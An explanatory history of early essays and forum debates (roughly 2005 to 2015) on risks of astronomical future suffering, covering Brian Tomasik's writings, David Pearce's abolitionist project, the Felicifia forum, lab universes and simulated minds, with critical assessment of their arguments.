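# Early essays on astronomical future suffering, from the mid-2000s to 2015

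## What were these essays, and what ideas do they assume?

Between about 2005 and 2015, a few writers argued that a technologically successful future could contain far more suffering than the present. A civilization that settled other planets could bring wild animals, which would suffer there from hunger and disease. With enough computing power, it could also run simulations whose inhabitants feel pain. The writers were mostly utilitarians, who judge an action by its effect on the total well-being of everyone affected. Many were also animal advocates or transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology). They published on their own websites and in forum threads, largely for readers who already shared some of these views. For most of the period, they had no institute to support their work and no agreed name for their concern.

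Brian Tomasik wrote much of this literature, at first under the pen name Alan Dawrst. According to Essays on Reducing Suffering's *History of This Website*, his writing habit began in 2003 in a high-school English class that required a 500-word journal entry every week, usually on a philosophical question. In June 2006 he sent some questions to David Pearce, a British philosopher who wanted to abolish suffering through biotechnology. Pearce urged him to start a website and reserved a domain for it. Until then Tomasik had been, by his own description, a very ordinary utilitarian who thought that creating new happy beings was a moral priority. During 2006 he came to think that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of experiences like torture. Two years later he changed the site's title from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering", partly because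 he no longer held the conventional utilitarian view and partly because almost everyone supports reducing suffering, whatever they think of utilitarians. He did this work in his spare time, while finishing a computer science degree at Swarthmore College in 2009 and then working on Bing's search results at Microsoft until 2013.

Other people shaped the argument but wrote less of it. Carl Shulman contributed one of the best-known scenarios and wrote a long rebuttal of the pessimistic conclusion. Robert Wiblin asked in 2011 for concrete examples of futures full of suffering, and Tomasik's answer grew into the group's central essay. Seth Baum founded Felicifia, the utilitarian forum where much of the debate took place. EA Forum's *Felicifia* lists Shulman, Tomasik and the philosopher Toby Ord among the forum's contributors. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, stressed how much value a long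 future could contain, and the pessimists took most of their vocabulary from him. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor later wrote for the Foundational Research Institute, which Tomasik helped start in 2013.

The central essay is Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011). Tomasik thinks space colonization would more likely than not increase the total amount of suffering, even if humans stay in control of it. He says explicitly that this claim does not account for happiness, which he grants colonization would plausibly increase too. Someone can therefore accept his prediction and still welcome colonization. Whether they should depends on how happiness ought to be weighed against suffering.

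### Three ways of weighing the same future

Classical utilitarianism puts happiness and suffering on one scale and subtracts suffering from happiness. Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so no amount of happiness can make up for any of it. Negative-leaning utilitarianism, which Knutsson and Vinding prefer to call "weak negative", is between the two. It counts happiness but holds that a great deal of it is needed to outweigh intense suffering. A person's exchange rate is the amount of happiness they think is needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. Negative and negative-leaning utilitarianism both belong to suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness.

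Suppose a colonized galaxy would contain 1,000 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering, and the alternative is an empty galaxy with a value of zero. On both the first and third views, the colonized galaxy's value is *H* − *kS*, where *H* is happiness, *S* is suffering and *k* is the exchange rate between them. On the classical view, *k* is 1.

| View | Value of the colonized galaxy | Compared with an empty one |
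|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1,000 − 10 = +990 | Better |
| Negative-leaning, exchange rate 50 | 1,000 − (50 × 10) = +500 | Better |
| Negative-leaning, exchange rate 1,000 | 1,000 − (1,000 × 10) = −9,000 | Worse |
| Negative | −10 | Worse |

The verdict reverses when the exchange rate passes the ratio of happiness to suffering, which here is 100 to 1. A negative-leaning utilitarian therefore needs to forecast that ratio before reaching a conclusion. Tomasik (2013) guessed that the ratio of expected pleasure to expected pain in humanity's future is between 1:1 and 10:1, and certainly not above 1,000:1, while his own exchange rate would exceed a million. With those numbers, it makes no practical difference whether he is a negative or a negative-leaning utilitarian.

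The forecast is open to dispute, however. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Althaus and Gloor reported that some prominent effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) put the ratio at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor thought that figure far too high. At that ratio, even an exchange rate like Tomasik's would be near the point where the answer changes. Another difficulty, as Socrethics points out, is that neither happiness nor suffering has an obvious natural unit, and Tomasik had to stipulate one by using the magnitudes that the median classical utilitarian would assign.

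Tomasik did not know which of the suffering-focused views he held, and his reason is a small puzzle. Three things seemed true to him:

- Enough happiness can outweigh a mild pain.
- No pain is infinitely worse than any other.
- No number of days in heaven would make up for one day in hell.

The three intuitions cannot all be true. If a day in hell is only finitely many times worse than a mild pain, then some large number of mild pains is at least as bad, and enough happiness to outweigh those pains would also outweigh the day in hell. Rejecting the first intuition gives negative utilitarianism, and rejecting the third gives the negative-leaning view. Rejecting the second gives threshold negative utilitarianism, on which suffering beyond a certain intensity is worse than any quantity of milder suffering.

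He challenged the threshold view with a chain of cases, comparing a day of burning at 1,000°C with ten days at 999°C, then a hundred days at 998°C, and so on. Each step seems worse overall than the one before, so there is no obvious place to put the threshold. He conceded that a brain might enter a quite different state at some point in the chain. He also noted that his refusal to trade the day in hell did not fade however long he thought about it.

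### Expected value

Nobody could say which of these futures would happen, so the essays use expected value. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An unlikely outcome can therefore matter more than a likely one if it would be much better or worse.

Tomasik applied this to insects in The Hoover Hog's *Worlds of Suffering* (2008), an interview he gave as "Alan Dawrst". He took the number of insects alive to be 10^18 and put his own probability that they can suffer at about 0.2. The case holds even at a much lower probability. At one in a million, the expected number of suffering insects is 10^18 × 10^−6 = 10^12, more than a hundred times the human population at the time. He compared taking such a small probability seriously to wearing a seat belt, which a driver may do even when 99.98 percent sure of arriving safely.

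The same interview shows that Tomasik was willing to act on expected-value calculations even when the probabilities were tiny. An atheist since the age of six, he had become a Christian because any nonzero probability of eternal punishment for unbelief seemed to him to outweigh every finite disadvantage. The interviewer also raised "Pascal's mugging", a problem devised by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a stranger demands money and threatens some unimaginably large harm. Tomasik answered that one should pay the five dollars if an accurate calculation favored it.

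Many readers will take such conclusions as evidence against the method. That objection applies less to the argument about space colonization, because Tomasik thought the bad outcome likely and did not need to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm. But the argument still requires estimating probabilities for things nobody has observed, such as machine consciousness, and those estimates are little more than considered guesses.

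### Terms borrowed from the study of existential risk

Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Extinction risk is narrower, covering only the danger that humanity dies out. If a civilization survived for millions of years under a stagnant tyranny, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. People often used the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters here because preventing extinction guarantees only that there is a future. A future can also contain vast suffering without being an existential catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk paper gives the example of a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones.

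Survival also leaves open who or what will be in charge. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how competition could eliminate everything people value. In one scenario, human minds copied into computers hand over more and more of their functions to specialized modules, because those that do so outcompete the rest. Eventually nothing conscious remains. In another, the survivors are conscious but do only unceasing, repetitive work. Bostrom considers both outcomes disasters, but a negative utilitarian would rank them very differently because the first contains no suffering.

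Bostrom thought that under some conditions only a singleton could prevent such outcomes. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a self-enforcing moral code could qualify. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton could stop arms races and a wasteful scramble for space. It would also concentrate risk, because a bad one would have no rivals to check it or outlast it. Tomasik adopted the idea and added that human values would prevail only if the singleton kept its goals stable, was not a blind optimizer, and had designers who cared about those values.

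The standard example of a blind optimizer is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is intelligent but has a goal humans find pointless, turning everything it can reach into paperclips. Tomasik used it in 2008 to make a point about ethics, when he wrote that nothing he could say would make such a machine start caring about suffering. The later essays use it as a test case for whether a future without human values would contain more suffering or less.

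### Dating texts that kept changing

Tomasik revised his essays for years, so the current version of an essay may mix sentences written a decade apart. Each essay gives the date of its last nontrivial update, but Tomasik (2018) warned in *About this site* that he had not necessarily reread the whole essay when he made that update. He suggested that scholars who must pick one year use the date of first publication. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* was first published in December 2011, had major updates in December 2012 and in March and October 2013, and was last changed in July 2019. Althaus and Gloor cite it as a work of 2013.

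Archived forum threads help to date the parts of the essay, which grew out of a Felicifia thread whose sections carry separate dates. The list of scenarios is from 13 December 2011, and the proposal to work on improving society's values came a year later. On 24 March 2013, Tomasik put the probability that colonization would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 75 percent. In the current essay, the figure is about 70 percent. The current essay also has a long argument for compromise with people who favor colonization, which is missing from the dated sections of the thread. Tomasik credits Shulman with pressing that argument on him and says that he resisted it at first. Citing the current text as "2011" therefore attributes to him a conciliatory position that he seems to have reached later.

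Fixed copies also help establish what Tomasik thought at a given date. A PDF of *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2015) is dated 9 April 2015, and its abstract, as recorded in the catalogue entry, states that colonization "would likely increase rather than decrease total suffering". The summary now on the web page is more cautious and opens with doubt about whether human values will shape colonization at all. The catalogue entry itself needs some care because it lists the publisher as the Center on Long-Term Risk, a name that the Foundational Research Institute adopted only later. The 2008 interview also preserves what Tomasik was prepared to say that October. Where no such copy survives, a passage in a revised essay is safe evidence only for what he thought by its last update.

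The main dates below come from Tomasik's own history of the site and from Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, a secondary compilation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2005 | Tomasik collects his philosophical journal entries and sends them to friends |
| June 2006 | Tomasik writes to Pearce and puts the essays online |
| Late 2006 to early 2007 | Baum opens the first Felicifia group forum |
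| 2008 | Tomasik retitles his site; Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper launch a new Felicifia; the Hoover Hog interview appears in October |
| July 2009 | Tomasik publishes "The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering" |
| December 2011 | Tomasik posts the first scenarios of astronomical future suffering |
| December 2012 | Shulman replies, and Tomasik expands the argument |
| July 2013 | The Foundational Research Institute begins work; Tomasik leaves Microsoft in October |
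| September 2014 | Tomasik starts moving the essays to a new domain named after reducing suffering |
| April 2015 | The dated PDF of *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* appears |

The term "s-risk", short for "suffering risk", came into use in 2016 with Althaus and Gloor's paper.

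## What did David Pearce's project to abolish suffering contribute?

When Tomasik wrote to him in 2006, David Pearce had been arguing for about a decade that technology could end suffering completely. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology (machines built at the molecular scale) would remove unpleasant experience from all sentient life over the next thousand years or so. He called this the abolitionist project, and in his own summary, BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he describes it as "ambitious, implausible, but technically feasible".

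### Replacing pain with gradients of well-being

Pearce argues that pain, anxiety and low mood spread because they helped animals pass on their genes, regardless of their effect on the animals' happiness. Contentment fades for the same reason. People adapt to good and bad fortune and drift back towards a set-point of well-being, a pattern psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk he gave at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere, Pearce cites twin studies as evidence that this set-point is partly heritable. He infers that no improvement in people's surroundings can end suffering. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* illustrates the point with John Stuart Mill, who concluded as a depressed young man that achieving all his political aims would not make him happy. Pearce expects virtual reality to prove the point, because people who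 can have any surroundings they like will still get bored and anxious.

That leaves changing the brain, and the talk compares three ways to do it. The first is wireheading, which means directly stimulating the brain's pleasure centres through implanted electrodes. It doesn't lose its effect with use, but people in constant, uniform bliss would stop responding to their surroundings and wouldn't want to raise children. The second is better drugs, which could help for a time. Pearce's early example is iproniazid, a tuberculosis drug that made many patients unexpectedly happy in the early 1950s. The third is changing our genes, and Pearce puts most of his hope in this. A small minority of people are "hyperthymic", meaning very happy nearly all the time without being manic, and they still respond sensibly to events. Pearce wants everyone to inherit that temperament, and later a much stronger version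 of it.

Pearce argues that people who cannot suffer could still notice danger, because a nervous system has to register that one state is worse than another, but neither state has to be bad. Suppose a person's experiences range from −5 to +5 on a scale where zero is neutral. If 50 were added to each, they would range from 45 to 55. The differences that make the person withdraw a hand from a hot stove would be as large as before, but none of the experiences would hurt. Pearce calls these differences "gradients" of well-being. He suggests that one way to build them is to connect the nerves that signal injury to cells that merely produce less pleasure than their neighbours.

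Pearce rejects the objection that the low end of such a scale would come to feel like pain. He argues that the lesser of two pleasures needn't hurt, just as the lesser of two pains isn't pleasant. He is less sure that a painless signal could do everything pain does. Robots can already avoid damage, presumably without feeling anything, but he grants that some kinds of judgement or self-examination might require unpleasant feelings, which would narrow the project's appeal. Hyperthymic people are better evidence than robots, since they show that people can function well in a consistently high mood. But nothing in Pearce's description suggests that they are unable to feel pain, so they don't show that a person can do without it.

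### Would people choose it?

Pearce expects suffering to be abolished mainly because he thinks parents will soon choose their children's genes. Most would pick a cheerful temperament over a gloomy one, if only because cheerful children are more fun to raise. One objection is that ambitious parents will care more about success than happiness. He replies that depressed children compete badly, so even these parents will avoid genes for depression.

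A more damaging objection is that some people will go on having children in the ordinary way, so the old genes will survive. Pearce accepts that suffering would then persist. To save his prediction, he adds a second: medicine will stop ageing, and a population that no longer dies of old age will have to limit births, which would end reproduction left to chance. He admits that libertarians will dislike this. Elsewhere he insists that nobody should have to be happy against their will, since even a hint of compulsion would cause distress and turn people against the project. He can reply that the end of ageing, rather than abolitionism, would make these controls necessary. Even so, ending suffering completely now depends on collective control over who is born, rather than on parents freely choosing to have happy children.

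Pearce answers more briefly those who doubt that permanent happiness is possible or desirable. Some think happiness needs sadness for contrast, but he points out that some people are miserable all their lives without any happy memories to compare. Others fear that happy people would achieve nothing. He replies that low mood tends to make people passive and that a well-designed high mood would strengthen motivation. He takes more seriously the worry that humanity might get permanently stuck in a state better than today's but far from the best available. He argues that happier people explore more and so are less likely to get stuck, though he says only that this lowers the risk.

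### Wild animals and predators

Pearce argues that most suffering happens to animals other than humans. He expects meat grown from cells to end factory farming, because people will accept the moral case against slaughter more readily once they have a cheaper and tastier alternative. Hunger, disease and predation would remain in the wild, so he extends the project to every species. He predicts that the last unpleasant experience on Earth will occur before the year 4000 and may be a minor pain in an obscure sea creature.

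In the manifesto, Pearce proposed keeping herbivores in managed habitats and controlling their numbers with long-acting contraceptives, and he saw no good reason to keep breeding big cats. BLTC Research's *Reprogramming Predators*, which Pearce wrote in 2009 and last updated in 2015, sets out two options. Humans could give carnivores contraceptives and let them die out, or feed them cultured meat and change their behaviour through genetic engineering or implants that reward peaceful conduct. To suggest that the second option might work, he describes Kamunyak, a lioness in Kenya who adopted a baby oryx at least six times between 2002 and 2004 and protected each one from other predators. One animal's unusual behaviour is weak evidence for redesigning a species, but it does show that a lion can treat prey as young to be cared for.

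Pearce doesn't think it matters much whether a lion that doesn't hunt is still a lion. A cure for violent psychopathy would also take away part of a killer's identity, and few people would object to it for that reason. Male lions who take over a pride kill the cubs of the male they defeat, and Pearce sees no reason to protect that behaviour just because it is natural.

The ecological objection is harder to answer. An io9 interviewer warned Pearce that removing predators could be disastrous. Pearce agreed that predators keep herbivore numbers down, but compared them with malarial mosquitoes, which do the same to humans. He would use contraception instead, which managers of South Africa's Kruger National Park had already tried on elephants. However, an ocean is much harder to manage than a park with a few large species, and his plan for the oceans relies on tiny robots and computing power that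 don't yet exist. BLTC Research concedes that abolitionism is "more of a sketch than a blueprint" and calls for computer modelling of side effects before anyone intervenes.

Even if all this becomes possible, people still have to want it. *The Abolitionist Project* relies here on what Pearce calls the Principle of Weak Benevolence. He says most shoppers will buy free-range eggs if they cost a penny more than eggs from caged hens, but sales fall sharply if they cost 20 pence more. His argument therefore doesn't require future people to be kinder than people are now, as long as technology makes kindness almost free.

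### What his ethics implies about extinction

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, though he grants that making happy people happier has some non-moral value. He says no amount of happiness elsewhere could justify Auschwitz. He concludes that, from a purely ethical point of view, it wouldn't matter if everything ceased to exist, and that there would be a duty to end the world if that were possible and were the only way to end its suffering.

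But Pearce thinks it isn't the only way, because biotechnology could end suffering and leave life in place. He therefore says that negative and classical utilitarians should support the same programme. His later essays rely on that agreement. In the 2007 talk, he describes abolitionism as "Bentham plus biotechnology", after the founder of classical utilitarianism, and also argues for it from Buddhism and from ordinary sympathy with people in pain. He mentions scanning people into computers by a process that destroys their bodies, but calls it a "holocaust option" and declines to consider it.

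The agreement depends on optimism about abolishing suffering, so someone who shares Pearce's ethics but thinks abolition unlikely can't use it to avoid the conclusion about ending the world. The two kinds of utilitarian would also disagree about priorities while anything still suffered, since a negative utilitarian would regard the pursuit of ever greater pleasure as frivolous until then. Pearce accepts that this may be right.

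### The cosmic rescue mission

If suffering matters wherever it occurs, abolishing it on Earth isn't enough. Pearce first raises this point while explaining why humanity shouldn't settle for mindless bliss. Animals on other planets might be suffering with nobody there intelligent enough to help them, and what he calls "inter-stellar rescue missions" would need people who can still plan and do research.

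*Objections*, the part of the manifesto that Pearce kept extending after 1995, has a longer discussion, which answers a challenge he credits to Tom Murcko. Suppose that the abolitionist project is right and applies to all sentient beings. Then humans ought to spread through the universe as fast as is practical, ending suffering as they go. But if the universe holds millions of intelligent species, some are almost certainly far more advanced than humans. Murcko considers three possibilities:

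- They share the abolitionists' goals and methods, in which case they can do the job better and probably don't need human help.
- They share the goals but prefer other methods. Humans should then defer to them, even if their method includes eliminating life on Earth.
- They have different goals, and whichever species is most advanced will probably get its way whatever humans do.

Abolishing suffering on Earth might still be worthwhile, but Murcko concludes that its value would be "local and temporary".

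Pearce disputes the premise that there are millions of intelligent species. Astronomers have found no signals, artefacts or galaxy-wide engineering, and he tentatively takes the silence at face value. If no other spacefaring civilization exists within a few billion light years, then "It's up to us." But animals could still exist elsewhere, because present instruments couldn't detect them. Life appeared early in Earth's history, which may mean that it starts easily, but nobody can yet explain how it started, and complex life may have needed a series of unlikely events. If complex life did evolve elsewhere, Pearce expects it to be carbon-based and to feel pleasure and pain, since these are an efficient way to guide an animal's behaviour. Roughly the same biological remedies should then work on it.

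The rescue itself would use von Neumann probes, robots that travel to other stars and build copies of themselves from the materials they find there. Pearce thinks these feasible but grants several obstacles:

- Reaching every part of even one galaxy would take millions of years, perhaps tens of millions.
- No human society has ever had the political unity to sustain such a project.
- The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so only the local supercluster of galaxies may ever be within reach.

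He also grants that people rarely foresee the results of their actions even five years ahead, but he replies that doing nothing has unforeseen results too. A person who pulls a drowning toddler from the water can't rule out that the child will be the grandfather of another Hitler, and pulls the child out anyway. The comparison is a good argument against the view that one should never act under uncertainty. It supports the mission less well, because the toddler's rescuer can see that someone needs help, while we don't know whether there is anyone for the mission to rescue.

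Pearce thinks that if Earth has the only sentient life within reach, humans will have met their obligations once they have ended suffering here. They could then retire into private happiness, or "build heaven-on-earth and terraform it beyond". Either way, suffering on Earth would end before life spread beyond it. Later writers questioned that order, and disagreed about whether a spacefaring civilization would be more likely to rescue suffering animals or to create more of them.

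### From a manifesto to Tomasik's website

Abolitionism had little organised support in these years. In 1998 Pearce and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association (now called Humanity+, as EA Forum notes), but it promoted transhumanism in general and, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, mainly held discussions on the internet. Pearce published many of his own web pages under the name BLTC Research. He also gave talks, including one at a Harvard transhumanist conference in 2010, where a critic from The New Atlantis heard little that was new. In his essay on predators, Pearce was still calling for research programmes and advocacy groups. His influence came mostly through his writing and his correspondence with people who contacted him.

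Tomasik was one of them. Reading *The Hedonistic Imperative* prompted the questions he sent in June 2006, and Pearce reserved the domain utilitarian-essays.com for him. According to Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik learned HTML to convert his essays for the site, and Pearce and James Evans helped him with it until 2014.

Tomasik says his change of view during 2006 was influenced by Pearce's writing on how bad suffering is and by a friend who believed that happiness could never outweigh extreme suffering. His essays gradually came to reflect the new view, and the new title of 2008, which a friend had suggested, made the change public. Tomasik recalled this years later, but he also kept a copy of his essays as they stood in June 2006, which shows what he believed before the change. Pearce, in turn, linked to Tomasik's 2009 essay on wild-animal suffering from his own page on predators.

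Tomasik adopted Pearce's concern for every sentient creature but not his confidence about where technology was heading. Pearce treats advanced technology mainly as a way to end suffering, while the later essays discuss whether it will spread suffering. The two views differ most over computers. In *The Abolitionist Project*, Pearce doubts that any conventional computer will ever be conscious in an interesting way. He suggests that people might one day hand over everything unpleasant to machines, assuming the machines needn't feel it. If that assumption is wrong, this would move the suffering into machines, where it could multiply.

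The egg example can also support a gloomier forecast than Pearce's. If 20 pence is enough to deter most shoppers, a civilization that found suffering useful, or merely expensive to prevent, might well tolerate a lot of it.

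## How did the Felicifia forum develop these ideas?

People who shared Pearce's and Tomasik's concerns could argue about them on Felicifia. Seth Baum started it as a personal blog on 3 September 2006. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's "felicific calculus", a scheme for adding up the pleasures and pains an act produces. By December, according to *Timeline of effective altruism*, Baum was running a community site of the same name. Activity there soon faded. *Timeline of Felicifia* records that Baum opened a discussion of the site's future in August 2008, and that Sasha Cooper and Ryan Carey launched a new forum around October.

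Carey had just begun medical school and had only recently learned what utilitarianism was. Carey (2012) recalled in *Drawing my adminsitrative role at Felicifia to a close* that the forum ran on Pearce's servers with technical help from James Evans. The two men also kept Tomasik's website going.

In *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, Anthis (2022) names sixteen forum members who stayed active in effective altruism after 2012. They include Tomasik, Shulman, Ord and Wiblin, as well as the Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta and Will MacAskill, who founded the charity-pledge organisation Giving What We Can with Ord. Some members were very young. Anthis was still at high school in January 2010 when he asked the forum which careers would do the most good. A few people did much of the writing. Post counts in the surviving copy of the forum show 1,130 posts by Tomasik and 1,065 by "Arepo",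 who was Carey's fellow administrator and evidently Cooper.

### What members could take for granted

In the new forum's first weeks, its two administrators tried to agree on a slogan. Arepo (2008), in *Felicifia taglines*, proposed "Where empathy meets logic", and the discussion turned to whom the forum was for. Arepo wanted members to be able to assume utilitarianism and discuss what followed from it, so that someone who asked about income redistribution wouldn't have to defend the whole theory against people who believed in inviolable rights. Non-utilitarians were welcome, but Arepo feared that on such a small forum even well-meaning critics could swamp everyone else. Carey thought more critics would improve the members' arguments, but came to agree that they shouldn't interrupt threads about applying the theory.

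Most members also rejected speciesism, the view that a being's suffering matters less because of its species. Peter Hurford, who later ran the forum, wrote in 2012 that only one other new effective altruist group shared this commitment. Someone worried about insects on other planets could therefore start a discussion on Felicifia about how many there might be, without first explaining why insects matter, as they would have had to on most websites.

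This made strange subjects easy to discuss and kept discussions civil. In 2012 Arepo couldn't remember a single flame war. But it also meant that members challenged the basic premises less than people elsewhere would have. Shulman raised the most serious objection to Tomasik's argument about lab universes. He accepted that one should compare total outcomes but questioned whether the total would change.

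### How to make a universe

A lab universe is a new universe that, on some physical theories, an advanced civilization could create from a small amount of matter. *The New York Times* reported in 1987 that the physicist Alan Guth and his colleagues at MIT were looking for a way to create one, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Phenomena, Comment and Notes* later described the work for general readers. Tomasik added the question of what would happen to the inhabitants, in an essay now on Reducing Suffering.

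The physics starts from inflation, the theory that the very early universe briefly expanded exponentially. Ordinary matter thins out as space expands, but an inflating region keeps the same energy density, so its total energy grows with its volume. If its width doubles ten times, its volume and energy both grow about a billionfold. The negative energy of gravity balances this gain, so energy is conserved. A tiny seed could therefore become as large as the observable universe. Andrei Linde, one of the theory's founders, estimated that a milligram of matter in the right state might be enough.

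In many versions of the theory, inflation never stops everywhere at once. It ends in one patch, which becomes an ordinary universe with stars and perhaps planets, while the space around that patch keeps expanding and producing more patches. Physicists call this eternal inflation. If someone started it in a laboratory, it would keep making universes forever, which is why Linde says a milligram could yield "not one universe but infinitely many".

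Nobody knows how to create a universe in a laboratory. Edward Farhi and Guth found in 1987 that, on plausible assumptions, a new universe would have to begin from a singularity, a point where the equations break down and which no experimenter could produce. Quantum effects might remove this requirement. In 2006 Nobuyuki Sakai and colleagues suggested starting instead from a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, and making it inflate by firing other particles at it. Physicists have never found a monopole, and no existing accelerator has enough energy to make one. Guth said that lab universes seemed "a little less likely now than" they had ten years earlier.

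### From one universe to infinite suffering

Tomasik next argues from probability theory. Suppose each new universe has some chance *p* of containing suffering, independent of the others. The chance that none of *n* universes contains suffering is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls towards zero as *n* grows. Even if *p* is only one in a million, the chance that ten million universes all contain no suffering is about 1 in 22,000. With infinitely many universes, infinitely many will almost surely contain suffering, by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma.

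Tomasik also makes the more vivid claim that every possible history would occur, including infinitely many repetitions of the Holocaust. Infinity alone doesn't guarantee this. As the cosmologist Alex Vilenkin points out, the odd numbers go on forever without including a 2. But Vilenkin and Jaume Garriga had argued that only finitely many histories of a given length are possible, and inflation sets each universe's starting conditions at random, so every possible history occurs. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2003) had already considered what infinitely many civilizations like ours would mean for ethics. Tomasik doesn't rely on the number of histories being finite, since his main conclusion needs only a nonzero *p*.

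Tomasik told The Hoover Hog that the same reasoning also implies infinite happiness. He expected suffering to dominate because simple sentient life, at the level of insects or fish, probably arises on many more planets than intelligent life does. Small animals usually have far more young than can survive, so most would die before maturity. But if total happiness and total suffering are both infinite, the difference between them is undefined. To say that suffering dominates, he has to compare how common each is in a typical universe rather than compare the totals.

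In his essay, he also tries to persuade people who don't share his ethics. He argues that anyone who says "never again" about the Holocaust should hesitate to repeat it, and that anyone who thinks a good god wouldn't have made a world like ours shouldn't make one either. He also appeals to the view that creating a miserable life is worse than failing to create a happy one.

Tomasik was worried about lab universes before he joined the new forum. The Hoover Hog's interviewer asked about his published concern with them in October 2008, and his forum account dates from 28 October, the day before the interview appeared. He probably wrote the first version of the essay between 2006, when he turned his focus to suffering, and October 2008. Several of the physics articles he cites are also from 2006, though he could have added those later. The current text has passages from 2017 or later, including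 one on the science writer Zeeya Merali's report that Eduardo Guendelman, a physicist working on baby universes, compared deciding to make such a universe with deciding to have a child.

### Would anything really be added?

Shulman objected that if the multiverse (the whole collection of universes) is already infinite, it contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering whatever anyone does. An experimenter could at most change the "measure" of each kind of universe, meaning its share or weight within the whole. Physicists don't agree on how to assign these weights. Shulman said that on several accounts, making baby universes would leave the measure unchanged, and that on others, different actions could more than offset the effect.

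Tomasik replied with two pictures of the multiverse. If it is like an endless checkerboard, adding squares achieves nothing, because the board is exactly the same afterwards. But it might instead be like an endless collection of bubbles, with one above every whole number. If a second bubble is added above each multiple of 25, mathematicians would still call the old and new collections the same size, since their bubbles can be paired off one to one. Yet it seems natural to say that there are now more bubbles. Tomasik leaned towards the second picture but said he might change his mind if counting individual universes turned out to be a confusion.

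The bubble picture helps him less than it first seems to. Something seems to have been added because every stretch of 100 numbers now has 104 bubbles above it instead of 100. That figure is a density, which is itself a kind of measure, and it depends on taking the numbers in their usual order. If they were rearranged so that multiples of 25 came up every second place, the increase would be 50 percent. Universes don't come in an agreed order, so intuition about bubbles can't settle how much an experimenter would add. Guth gave another reason to doubt that the effect would be large. On his theory, natural universes multiply on time scales as short as 10^−37 seconds, and laboratory production would start billions of years behind. He left open whether a very advanced civilization could do better.

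Shulman's objection doesn't apply if the multiverse is finite, because extra universes would then plainly add suffering. Nobody knows whether it is finite, so the objection doesn't refute Tomasik's argument, but it does take away much of the force of the word "infinite". Tomasik's argument also shares a weakness with Pascal's wager, the reasoning that had led him to Christianity. When the possible harm is infinite, a one percent chance and a one-in-a-trillion chance of it have the same infinite expected harm, so expected value can't help decide which danger to work on first.

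Tomasik says he might prefer people who don't focus on suffering to accept Shulman's view, because someone who wants more copies of whatever they value would have less reason to make universes if the number of universes didn't count. This reason for wanting others to hold the view has no bearing on whether it is true.

### Would anyone want to do it?

A new universe would be useless to its makers, who could not enter it, draw energy from it, watch it develop or even confirm that it existed. It would separate from ours at once and, from outside, look like a microscopic black hole that soon vanished. Linde thought the makers could send a message to its inhabitants only by writing it into the new universe's physical constants.

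Tomasik feared that people would create lab universes anyway, out of curiosity or vanity, and quoted the physicist Brian Greene, who admitted that the temptation might be hard to resist. He also asked about 100 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, whether they would favour creating such universes. Of these, 37 said they would and 62 said they would not. Tomasik called for further surveys. He doesn't report the wording of the question or what respondents knew about the idea, and Mechanical Turk workers aren't a cross-section of the public. Even with a random sample of that size, the true level of support could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

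Majority opposition to creating new universes would offer little protection if one well-equipped laboratory could go ahead alone. Humans might not make the decision, either. Tomasik suggested that a powerful AI might have goals that extend to other universes. A paperclip maximizer would aim for paperclips wherever they could exist, while an AI built to keep the United States dominant in this galaxy might have no reason to create another universe.

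If the creators of a new universe could choose its physical laws, as Linde hoped, they might in principle choose laws that rule out life. Tomasik asked how much control they would have but didn't try to answer. He doubted that an advanced civilization could slow the natural production of universes, and guessed that most civilizations would rather have more universes than fewer.

### Suffering in simulations

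Simulated worlds raise a similar worry but don't require exotic physics. The Hoover Hog interviewer suggested that sadistic hobbyists might one day build them to torture the inhabitants. Tomasik wasn't sure simulated minds could be conscious, but if they could, he thought indifference was more likely than cruelty to make them suffer. He applied this to our own world too, saying that if we are living in a simulation, the amount of suffering in it suggests that whoever runs it doesn't care.

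He had in mind Bostrom's simulation argument, which concludes that at least one of three statements is true: almost all civilizations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that survive want to run them, or we are almost certainly living in one. Pearce discusses the argument on HedWeb, the site that carries his manifesto, and in effect adds a fourth possibility. Future civilizations might run plenty of ancestor simulations with nobody conscious inside them, in which case Bostrom's three statements could all be false. Bostrom's argument assumes that a computer carrying out the right computations would have experiences, and Pearce rejects that assumption rather than the argument's logic. He thinks consciousness may depend on physical features of living brains that a simulation would describe without reproducing, much as a simulated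 hurricane doesn't make anything wet.

Pearce then argues that even if he is wrong about this, our descendants still wouldn't recreate the past. The phrase "running an ancestor simulation" sounds harmless, but it would mean staging Auschwitz again. The same computing power could simulate a paradise, and Pearce expects greater intelligence to bring greater empathy. He admits that his case is "long on rhetorical questions and short on definitive proof". It also covers only deliberate re-creations of history. Most of it wouldn't apply to a civilization that simulated minds for some other purpose without asking whether they could suffer.

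### What began on the forum

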